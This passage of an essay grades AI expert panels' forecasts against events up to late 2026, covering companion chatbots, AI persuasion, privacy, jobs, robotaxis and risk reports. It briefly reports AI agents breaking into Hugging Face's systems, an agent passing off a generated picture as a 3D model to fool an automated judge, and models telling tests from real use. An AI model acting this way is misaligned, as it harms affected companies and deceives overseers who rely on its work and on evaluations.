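The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. As of 25 October 2026, Moen had found no case in which a court held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. More rulings may come, because eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults.

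Legislators have acted faster than judges. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes a law that, from January 2027, bars companion chatbots from suggesting to anyone under 18 that they are real people with emotions or have a real relationship with the child. It also bars them from using flattery or encouraging secrecy. The law goes further than the EPSRC rule, which allowed a robot to give a false impression as long as people could check what it was. California now requires developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits.

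Some critics think legislators are moving too fast. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills and warned of "moral panic". Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, would rather see parental controls and safeguards against documented harms than age verification and blanket bans. The trials give this view some support, since their average effects were small, but they tested adults, and the New York law protects children. A policy analyst quoted by ABC News said the law doesn't make clear where ordinary friendly conversation ends and banned behaviour begins.

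### Persuasion

Horvitz asked in 2014 what would happen to democracy when developers could optimise systems to make people "believe differently and to vote differently", especially by stealth. Two years later, AI100's panel wrote one paragraph on politics, which mentioned social media bots and automated calls meant to keep people from voting. The panel also imagined, in its entertainment chapter, media companies becoming "Big Brothers" that controlled which ideas each person saw.

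In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much conversations with 19 language models changed the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but that close to a third of the model's factual claims would be inaccurate.

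In a follow-up a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the original change remained. The results support Horvitz's emphasis on optimisation more than the common fear that AI will persuade by exploiting each person's profile.

Votes are harder to change than opinions on single issues. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the candidates. Their paper, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), reports that the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points.

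The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that gave evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and had not risen again two months later.

None of these experiments tests Horvitz's worry about stealth very well, because the participants had agreed to take part in a study and to hold a conversation. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. In the closest test, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They reported in a draft that the comments were several times as persuasive as those of ordinary users. But they abandoned publication after an outcry over the lack of consent,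 so the result is weak evidence.

Horvitz had also asked whether machines that sound human on the telephone should have to say that they are automated. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that European law now includes disclosure rules for AI. These rules should help with honest companies, but criminals who clone voices will ignore them.

### Privacy

Horvitz's questions about privacy covered both what people told machines and what machines could infer about them. He listed inferences about identity, location, health, beliefs and "weaknesses", and asked how people might be protected from unwanted inferences.

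Language models have made such inferences cheap. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked for facts such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do the work. One example comment mentions waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre Melbourne is known for. The writer never names the city, so deleting names and addresses would not hide it. The users studied had posted a lot in public, and a model will infer less about someone who writes little.

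AI100's panel raised the possibility that human-like machines could get people to reveal more about themselves. It cited two older experiments with conflicting results. In one, people were more likely to say when they were born if the computer first told them when it was built. In the other, people skipped sensitive questions when the interface had human features. Kirk and colleagues' trial only slightly supports the first result. Participants' comfort with telling the AI personal things already averaged 68 out of 100, and the warm versions added about 2.5 points.

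Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, in a case that involved both attachment and privacy. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company then put its app and user data up for sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale. They said the data included intimate conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

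The first bidder, a company incorporated the day before Character.AI chose it, offered $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported that the same bidder had won with an offer of over $32 million and said that the new owner would uphold the platform's safety standards. Neither the 2009 panel nor AI100 had discussed what should happen to private information people had confided when the company holding it fails.

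The 2009 panel's one clear proposal on privacy was to redouble research on using AI to protect it, so that companies could personalise services without exposing their users. Some of this research came into use. In 2016 Apple began collecting some usage data with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the results. The US Census Bureau used the same approach to publish the 2020 census. Since 2017 Google has improved its phone keyboard with federated learning, which trains a model on people's phones and collects only the resulting changes to the model.

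These methods have had much less effect on chatbots. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained entirely with differential privacy, and said that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Protecting training data also doesn't protect conversations stored on a company's servers, or stop someone from using a model to infer where the writer of a public comment lives. The panel's advice was sound, but the methods it led people to hope for solve only part of the problem Horvitz described five years later.

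### How little the panels recommended

The panels chose these questions well, since courts, legislators or large research teams now work on each of the three subjects. But the panels rarely said who should act. None of AI100's three general policy recommendations mentions simulated emotion or persuasion, although the third, to increase funding for research on AI's social effects, would cover both.

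Treating simulated feeling as entertainment also made it look less serious and more limited than it was. Character.AI likewise told the bankruptcy court that it was an AI "entertainment platform", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). But a third of the British participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial said beforehand that they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which people also use for work. A panel that expected each AI system to do one job had little reason to foresee that people would seek emotional support from the same systems they used at work.

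Horvitz proposed studying "dependencies" and "attractions" before the machines existed, by having a hidden person play the part of the AI. Such studies could have given companies an early idea of what to measure. But The New York Times reported that OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until it worked with MIT, when many millions of people were already using it.

The EPSRC group came closest to giving designers a rule they could follow. In 2016 a British standard on ethical design incorporated the group's principles, but it was written for robots, and most of the systems people now confide in are software.

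## The forecasts about jobs and self-driving cars

AI100's panel was much more definite about work and transport than about simulated feeling or persuasion. Events since 2016 bear on four of its forecasts:

- AI would "likely replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term".
- It was "highly unlikely" that AI would replace all human jobs within a generation.
- In the long run, many workers might lose well-paid "cognitive" jobs.
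- Self-driving transport would "soon be commonplace".

### The reasoning about jobs

The AI100 panel first noted that ordinary business software had mostly affected workers in the "skilled middle", such as travel agents, rather than the lowest or highest skilled. It expected AI to gradually widen the range of work considered routine. One of its examples was law, where software that extracted information from documents had automated parts of first-year lawyers' jobs but left most of a lawyer's work unchanged.

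The panel's belief in gradual change also led it to doubt that all jobs would disappear within a generation. The panel called that scenario "sudden" and gave no separate argument against it.

The panel was gloomier about the long run. It compared office workers with the middle-aged factory workers who had lost good jobs to automation, and thought "an even larger fraction" of the workforce might eventually lose cognitive jobs. Most people's labour might then no longer pay for a decent life. The panel suggested better public services or a guaranteed basic income as possible responses.

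### What payroll records show

Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist on the 2016 panel, has since helped produce some of the most detailed evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers each month. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks and split the ranking into fifths. The table shows how employment changed between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

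| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | about +4% |
| Aged 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | about −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |

The study's best-known figure, 19 percent, comes from the last two rows. If young workers' employment in exposed occupations had grown as fast as in less exposed ones, it would have reached 110 percent of its 2022 level. Instead it was at 89 percent, which is 19 percent less than 110. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

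The gap for young workers was 15 percent in the July 2025 data. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and it appears mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work themselves. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports a similar figure for American software developers, with employment among those aged 22 to 25 falling by nearly 20 percent while the number of older developers grew. Because this is a fall in the number employed rather than a gap between two groups, it is a larger change than the 19 percent might suggest.

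Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the pattern. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged around the time of the pandemic, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses unemployment insurance records and worker profiles to argue that the decline began before ChatGPT's release.

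That objection is serious, but it doesn't easily explain the later data. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against expensive borrowing as the main cause. AI probably caused some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

### Why other studies find so little

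The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. These results are compatible with a fall in employment among young workers. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) notes that workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment, so a fall of about 8 percent among them lowers the total by about 2 percent.

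Unemployment figures may not show the change either. If an employer stops recruiting beginners, the people it would have hired aren't counted as unemployed in that occupation. The same study found that the number of young workers fell but unemployment among them didn't rise, which suggests that fewer were being hired.

Research on individual companies is consistent with this. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes Hosseini and Lichtinger's study of résumés and job advertisements at American companies. Companies that adopted generative AI hired markedly fewer juniors after 2023, while their senior employment continued to grow. But companies that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways that affect hiring.

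Freelance markets react faster because clients can stop buying a service at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2 percent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports larger budgets and more hours for projects related to AI. Both companies benefit from that finding, but it fits the panel's expectation that AI would create work as well as remove it.

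The forecast that AI would replace tasks rather than jobs has therefore held for the workforce as a whole. Its weakness is that replacing tasks can also reduce the number of jobs. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the work of five junior analysts. No one's whole job has been automated, but four people can now do the work that five did, and the employer may not replace the next analyst who leaves. Or cheaper analysis may attract enough new customers to keep all five busy.

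The panel's example of first-year lawyers suggested that beginners might be affected first, since employers often give them the most routine tasks. But the panel described those who might lose out as mid-career workers.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests how much paid work AI agents could do, whereas payroll records show what employers have done so far. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth an average of $600 each. The projects span fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

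When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the earlier rise came from giving the agents better tools and feedback. For the tests that included Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety supplied a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision.

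Human judges are still important. When the center tried an automated judge, the automated judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a three-dimensional model, and a judge could notice that the model was crude and untextured only by opening it.

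A score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean AI can do 41.3 percent of jobs, because each project comes with written instructions, whereas an employee often has to work out what is needed and fit it in with colleagues' work. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65 percent on average against the organisation's list of requirements. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models in a later round met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

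These results still support "tasks rather than jobs", but a rise of almost 39 percentage points in thirteen months is a problem for the panel's reasoning, which described a slow widening of routine work. Employment could still change gradually, because employers may take years to reorganise around such agents.

The forecast about all jobs disappearing within a generation will remain unsettled well beyond 2030, and until the 2040s if a generation means 25 or 30 years. The index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, so even a perfect score would not prove the panel wrong. The hiring figures give early support to the warning about cognitive jobs, but its phrase "in the long run" sets no date by which it could be proved wrong.

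### Robotaxis in 2026

The panel was confident about self-driving cars because of recent progress. In 2004 no team finished DARPA's driverless race in the desert. By 2016 Google's cars were driving themselves on city streets. The panel expected sensors and software to surpass human perception "in the near future", and cited an article headlined "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020". The panel also predicted that city residents would own fewer cars and live further from work, and that traffic jams and parking problems would "become obsolete".

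Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, is now the clear leader in American driverless taxis. In October 2026, Herger reported in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* that Waymo operated about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 US metropolitan areas. At the start of September, it had more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, according to Bloomberg figures in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). Late in October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

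California publishes the best data on the use of self-driving cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. That is about 51,000 rides a day, or one for every 770 Californians.

Robotaxis are an ordinary sight in parts of San Francisco, but self-driving transport is not yet commonplace in the "typical North American city" the panel was asked about. The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, or roughly 70,000 for each Waymo car. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo wants to multiply its fleet by five in about fourteen months. If it did so and kept growing at the same rate until the end of 2030, it would have about 1.25 million cars, still under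 half a percent of today's registered vehicles. Its share of journeys would be larger than its share of vehicles, because each robotaxi carries far more passengers than a private car, and other companies would add to the self-driving total.

Self-driving transport could still become commonplace in many large cities by 2030, as forecast. It is much less likely to have reshaped cities by then, because people and businesses are slow to relocate even after transport improves.

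The panel also expected cars to become better drivers than people. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. This rate can't be compared directly with rates for human drivers, because California regulators count any contact, however minor, while figures for human drivers usually come from police or insurance records that miss small bumps. Waymo's own comparisons, which focus on more serious crashes, show a large advantage over human drivers.

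In its overview, the panel claimed that traffic jams would become obsolete, but in its transport chapter it warned that trips by empty vehicles could increase the total distance driven. Hubbard found that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California that quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. A growing fleet and preparation for new areas may explain part of the increase. The panel also listed flying vehicles in the overview as likely in the city of 2030, but in the transport chapter it did not expect them to become a common means of transport.

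The chapter also correctly predicted that people would work with self-driving cars remotely. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides.

### Why office work came first

The AI100 panel singled out taxi and truck driving as jobs in which AI was "poised to replace people". In many other fields, it expected AI to take over only some tasks at first. Ten years later, Waymo has a few thousand cars, while surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that close to half of American workers use AI.

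This is partly because a company can offer a new language model to millions of people through computers and phones they already own. Waymo has to buy and equip every car, and in California it needs the regulator's approval to expand into new areas. An office worker can also correct a model's bad draft before anyone else sees it, but a self-driving car may have less than a second to avoid a pedestrian.

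The panel knew about some of these difficulties. It wrote that deep learning was only beginning to influence robotics, largely because the necessary data were hard to collect, and that the difficulty of making reliable hardware was "not to be underestimated". But in 2016 cars were already driving themselves on real streets, no machine could hold a real conversation, and general-purpose models were not yet in view. It was therefore reasonable to expect driving to change first.

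The panel's proposals for better public services and a basic income would help people whichever jobs disappeared first. Retraining, its short-term remedy, depends much more on correctly predicting the order in which AI affects jobs, because a taxi driver who retrained as a programmer would have moved into an occupation that AI affected sooner.

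## What later panels added, kept and reversed

In September 2021, AI100 published its second panel's report, along with notes on the first report, from 2016. According to the notes, many of the harms that the 2016 panel had discussed were "no longer hypothetical", and the panel had left out security and geopolitics. The panel's focus on city life explains much of that omission.

AI100 also changed its method and now puts the same questions to a new panel every five years, so that readers can compare the answers. The questions cover dangers directly, whereas the first panel organised its work around city life.

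Despite the new questions, the 2021 panel was no more worried about loss of control. According to the World Economic Forum's (2021) summary, the panel thought fears of superintelligent machines and widespread job losses were still premature, because both would require far more capable AI. It worried more about incompetent machines than about brilliant and malevolent ones. Stanford HAI's announcement listed similar risks, such as discrimination by algorithms and people using AI to deceive others.

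The panel was right that the AI of 2021 was too weak to justify those fears, but in calling them "premature" it didn't indicate how quickly that might change. OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months after the report. Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, who sat on AI100's 2026 panel, said in an interview with hpd (*KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden*, 2026) that the 2021 report was very positive about the potential for rapid progress but failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment". He explained that researchers had expected to need new scientific ideas, then found that larger models and more data achieved a great deal with the old ones. Selman had given much the same explanation for why the field failed to predict deep learning, so specialists made a similar mistake twice in about a decade.

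The panel's concern about incompetence has held up only in part. AI systems still make basic errors, and people still rely on them too much. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did damage because they were good at hacking.

### AI100's 2026 report

AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Its members included Peter Norvig, who signed the 2015 open letter, and Toby Walsh, who compared experts' and the public's forecasts in 2017.

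Smith (2026) lists the panel's twelve takeaways in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. One nearly reverses the 2016 position: "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". In 2018, Grosz and Stone had also used the phrase "science fiction" for general-purpose AI. Wooldridge now says that general-purpose AI tools have gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality" since 2021.

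None of the takeaways mentions loss of control, and the one about science fiction doesn't specify which risks. The closest is the takeaway on cybersecurity, which covers people's abuse of AI but also says that powerful AI systems "might cause real-world harms" in this area. "Might" was already too weak by November, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems four months earlier. According to Rahwan, the panel did most of its writing at an Oxford workshop early in the year, which may explain the caution. The panel also warned that the report would be out of date by the time people read it.

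The 2026 panel was much more definite about misuse and war. It called cybersecurity a major area of risk, though AI100's 2016 panel had barely discussed it. It wrote that because of AI-generated images, audio and video, people could no longer assume that photographs and recordings are inherently trustworthy. It also said that military AI, which the 2016 panel had not studied, had become "a transformative force in active conflicts".

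The 2026 panel reversed one expectation about work from 2016, when the first panel thought that people would concentrate on complex reasoning and creative expression as machines took over other tasks. The 2026 panel wrote that AI was already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which people had believed were beyond its reach. But it didn't predict mass unemployment in any of its takeaways, and Constantin reports that it found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. "AI is not yet paying its way," the panel wrote. This fits the national studies that found no overall effect on employment, but it doesn't show that workers are safe, because a company can stop hiring beginners long before its investment in AI becomes profitable.

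### The other recent panels

In March 2025 AAAI published the report of another presidential panel, on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Its members included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel, and five others from that panel: Dietterich, Etzioni, Mackworth, Stone and Tambe. Russell, who had argued with the field about the risk for years, and Wooldridge were also members. The 2025 panel said that AI-driven cybercrime and autonomous weapons needed immediate attention, and that the technical and regulatory means of dealing with AI's risks were lacking.

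Unlike its predecessor, the panel also surveyed the wider field and published the results. Of the 475 people who responded, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Seventy percent opposed halting research on such systems until people had a way to control them fully.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the following February, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. Its experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so testers might miss dangerous abilities.

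The report defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Hugging Face break-in would not meet this definition, because OpenAI shut the agents down once it understood what was happening. It would meet a broader definition that counts temporary losses, so some of the disagreement about whether loss of control has begun is about how to define it.

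Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international report, has said the danger could grow even if models don't become malicious. In a discussion covered by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, he said that a person stays involved when using a chatbot, but an agent may work alone for hours or days. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," he said. The panels of 2009 and 2016 had mostly discussed whether machines would develop the wrong goals, and paid less attention to how often people would supervise them.

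The newest panel, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026), published a preliminary report in July 2026 intended to give governments a shared body of evidence. The UN panel's members come from countries including Chile, Senegal, China and Saint Kitts and Nevis, whereas most members of AI100's first panel worked in the United States. The UN panel also includes Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online.

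The UN panel's mandate includes recording where experts agree and where they disagree. Such a record would have improved the 2009 report, which gave no counts. But when the General Assembly created the panel in 2025, it restricted the panel to non-military uses, a limit AI100 also had early on.

### How experts now rank the risks

Panels usually describe risks without ranking them. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT study of 272 experts, ranked them using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This reduces the influence of the most senior or talkative members, but can also draw people towards the majority view.

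In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They judged 18 of the 24 risks to have more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual.

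That figure covers catastrophes of very different severity. The study's examples were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single large hurricane can cost $100 billion. Readers also can't add up the 18 risks, because the combined chance depends on how much they overlap. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent, but if one disaster would count under all 18 headings, it would be only 10 percent. Unlike the early panels' judgements, the study's forecast has a date and a rough threshold, so people can check it at the end of 2030.

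The table compares AI100's first report with three recent assessments. "Touched on" means that the panel mentioned a risk without examining it.

| Risk | AI100, 2016 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI100's takeaways, 2026 | Among the five most severe harms in the MIT study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | speculative | disputed | touched on | not by name |
| Cyberattacks | touched on | present concern | present concern | yes |
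| Biological misuse | absent | present concern | absent | yes |
| Military use | excluded by scope | no section | present concern | yes, as weapons |
| Widespread job loss | speculative | disputed | absent | no |
| Racing between companies | absent | no section | absent | yes |
| Concentrated control of AI | touched on | no section | present concern | yes |

### Risks the early reports left out

Omitting a risk is a different kind of error from misjudging it. Readers who see a risk called speculative at least learn that it exists and can ask for the reasons, but if a panel leaves it out, they may assume that nobody thought it important.

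Military use is the easiest omission to excuse, because AI100's committee said openly that it had left the subject out. White House staff covered the subject that same year and recommended a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons, so anyone who read both reports in 2016 would have known that the issue was serious.

Neither the 2009 report nor AI100's first report discusses people using AI to make a biological weapon, even though the 2009 panel had chosen to meet at Asilomar with biologists' earlier meeting there in mind. Dietterich and Horvitz came close in 2015 when they warned about autonomous systems that control equipment for making biologically active molecules, but they were worried about the system making mistakes rather than a terrorist asking it for advice.

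The belief that AI would stay specialised probably explains this gap. A program that classifies images can't coach a beginner through laboratory work, but a general-purpose model trained on scientific writing might. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. These inconclusive results are weaker evidence than a confirmed case of a model helping someone do so would be.

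People who work on national security now put this kind of misuse first. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, 72 percent of respondents ranked hostile uses of AI, such as making biological or cyber weapons, among their three greatest concerns. The respondents included former under secretaries in the US government and retired admirals and generals, according to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. These people spend their careers thinking about enemies, so their ranking may partly reflect their profession, just as the computer scientists' interest in verification did in 2009.

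The early panels also missed the danger that companies would neglect safety to beat their rivals. White House staff recommended monitoring AI progress in other countries, but mainly to keep track of the technology. This omission is harder to excuse than the biological one, because the idea was already in print. *Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2013 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of such a race. In the model, a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, so each team has a reason to take more risk when its rivals are close behind.

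Racing between AI companies became a prominent concern after ChatGPT showed how much demand there was for general-purpose models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter describing AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race". The MIT study's experts agreed that competition was among the worst dangers, but none of AI100's twelve takeaways in 2026 mentions companies cutting corners on safety. The closest is that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and have little consensus on how to govern it.

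AI100's first panel touched on concentrated control when it warned that AI could widen inequality if only some people had access to it and to the computing power and data behind it. The 2026 panel extended this concern from who would benefit to who would be in charge. It noted that a small number of American and Chinese organisations dominate the development of the most advanced AI and that the public has had little say.

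Scaling explains much of the change. Once developers found they could improve models by spending more on chips and data, the richest companies had an advantage that a clever university group could not easily match. The 2016 panel had no strong reason to expect this, because each application then seemed to need its own specialists.

### Whether to slow down

The panels now agree that AI's risks deserve work now, but researchers are divided about whether to slow its development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems. That seems to conflict with AAAI's survey, in which 70 percent opposed a halt.

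The two results can't establish that opinion has moved that far, because the surveys used different samples and asked different questions. AAAI asked about halting research until people could fully control the systems, a very demanding condition, while the later survey included the option of just slowing down. Still, most of the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 wanted the field to work on other problems first. Even bare majority support for slowing all frontier AI development would be a large move away from that position.

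### Grading the 2026 call about scaling

AI100's 2026 panel wrote that scaling (building AI with ever more data and computing power) had driven the main advances of the previous five years but was now "running into data and compute constraints". Constantin reports that the panel expected the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

It is too early to say whether this prediction will prove right, though part of it describes the move to reasoning models, which had already begun in 2024. It is less certain whether limits on data and computing power will hold AI back. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his March 2025 forecast that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data), reinforcement learning, extra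 computing time when a model answers, and better software around agents. In October 2026 he judged that all four were still working. This is a self-assessment, but he also admitted that his specific forecasts had been too slow.

The call rests on the premise that new, high-quality data are scarce and computing power for the leading models costs too much. It is plausible that data are scarce, although developers can partly get around this by training models on problems whose answers software can check. The claim about cost is harder to reconcile with the panel's own finding that investment in AI infrastructure is unprecedented. Companies are still spending, although they may never earn all the money back, as the panel feared.

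Respondents to AAAI's survey also had doubts about scaling, but they doubted that it would produce artificial general intelligence. Scaling could fail to do that and still produce much more capable and dangerous systems.

The call could be useful even if it is wrong. If better algorithms let smaller models do more, rules that apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power will miss some dangerous ones, so regulators have good reason to test what models can do, whether or not scaling slows. The call would do harm if people took it to mean that AI itself is about to slow down. A hurried reader could easily draw that conclusion from the headline of Constantin's article, that scaling "is running out of road". But the panel's final takeaway is that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

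The forecast's wording is its weakest part, because the panel named no date by which the constraints should become visible and "scaling" has at least two meanings. The forecast could prove correct if "scaling" means ever larger training runs, but it partly contradicts itself if the word means using more computing power in any form, since letting models reason for longer is also a kind of scaling. It would have been much easier for the next panel to check a forecast that the computing power behind the largest training runs would grow more slowly from 2026 to 2031 than from 2021 to 2026.
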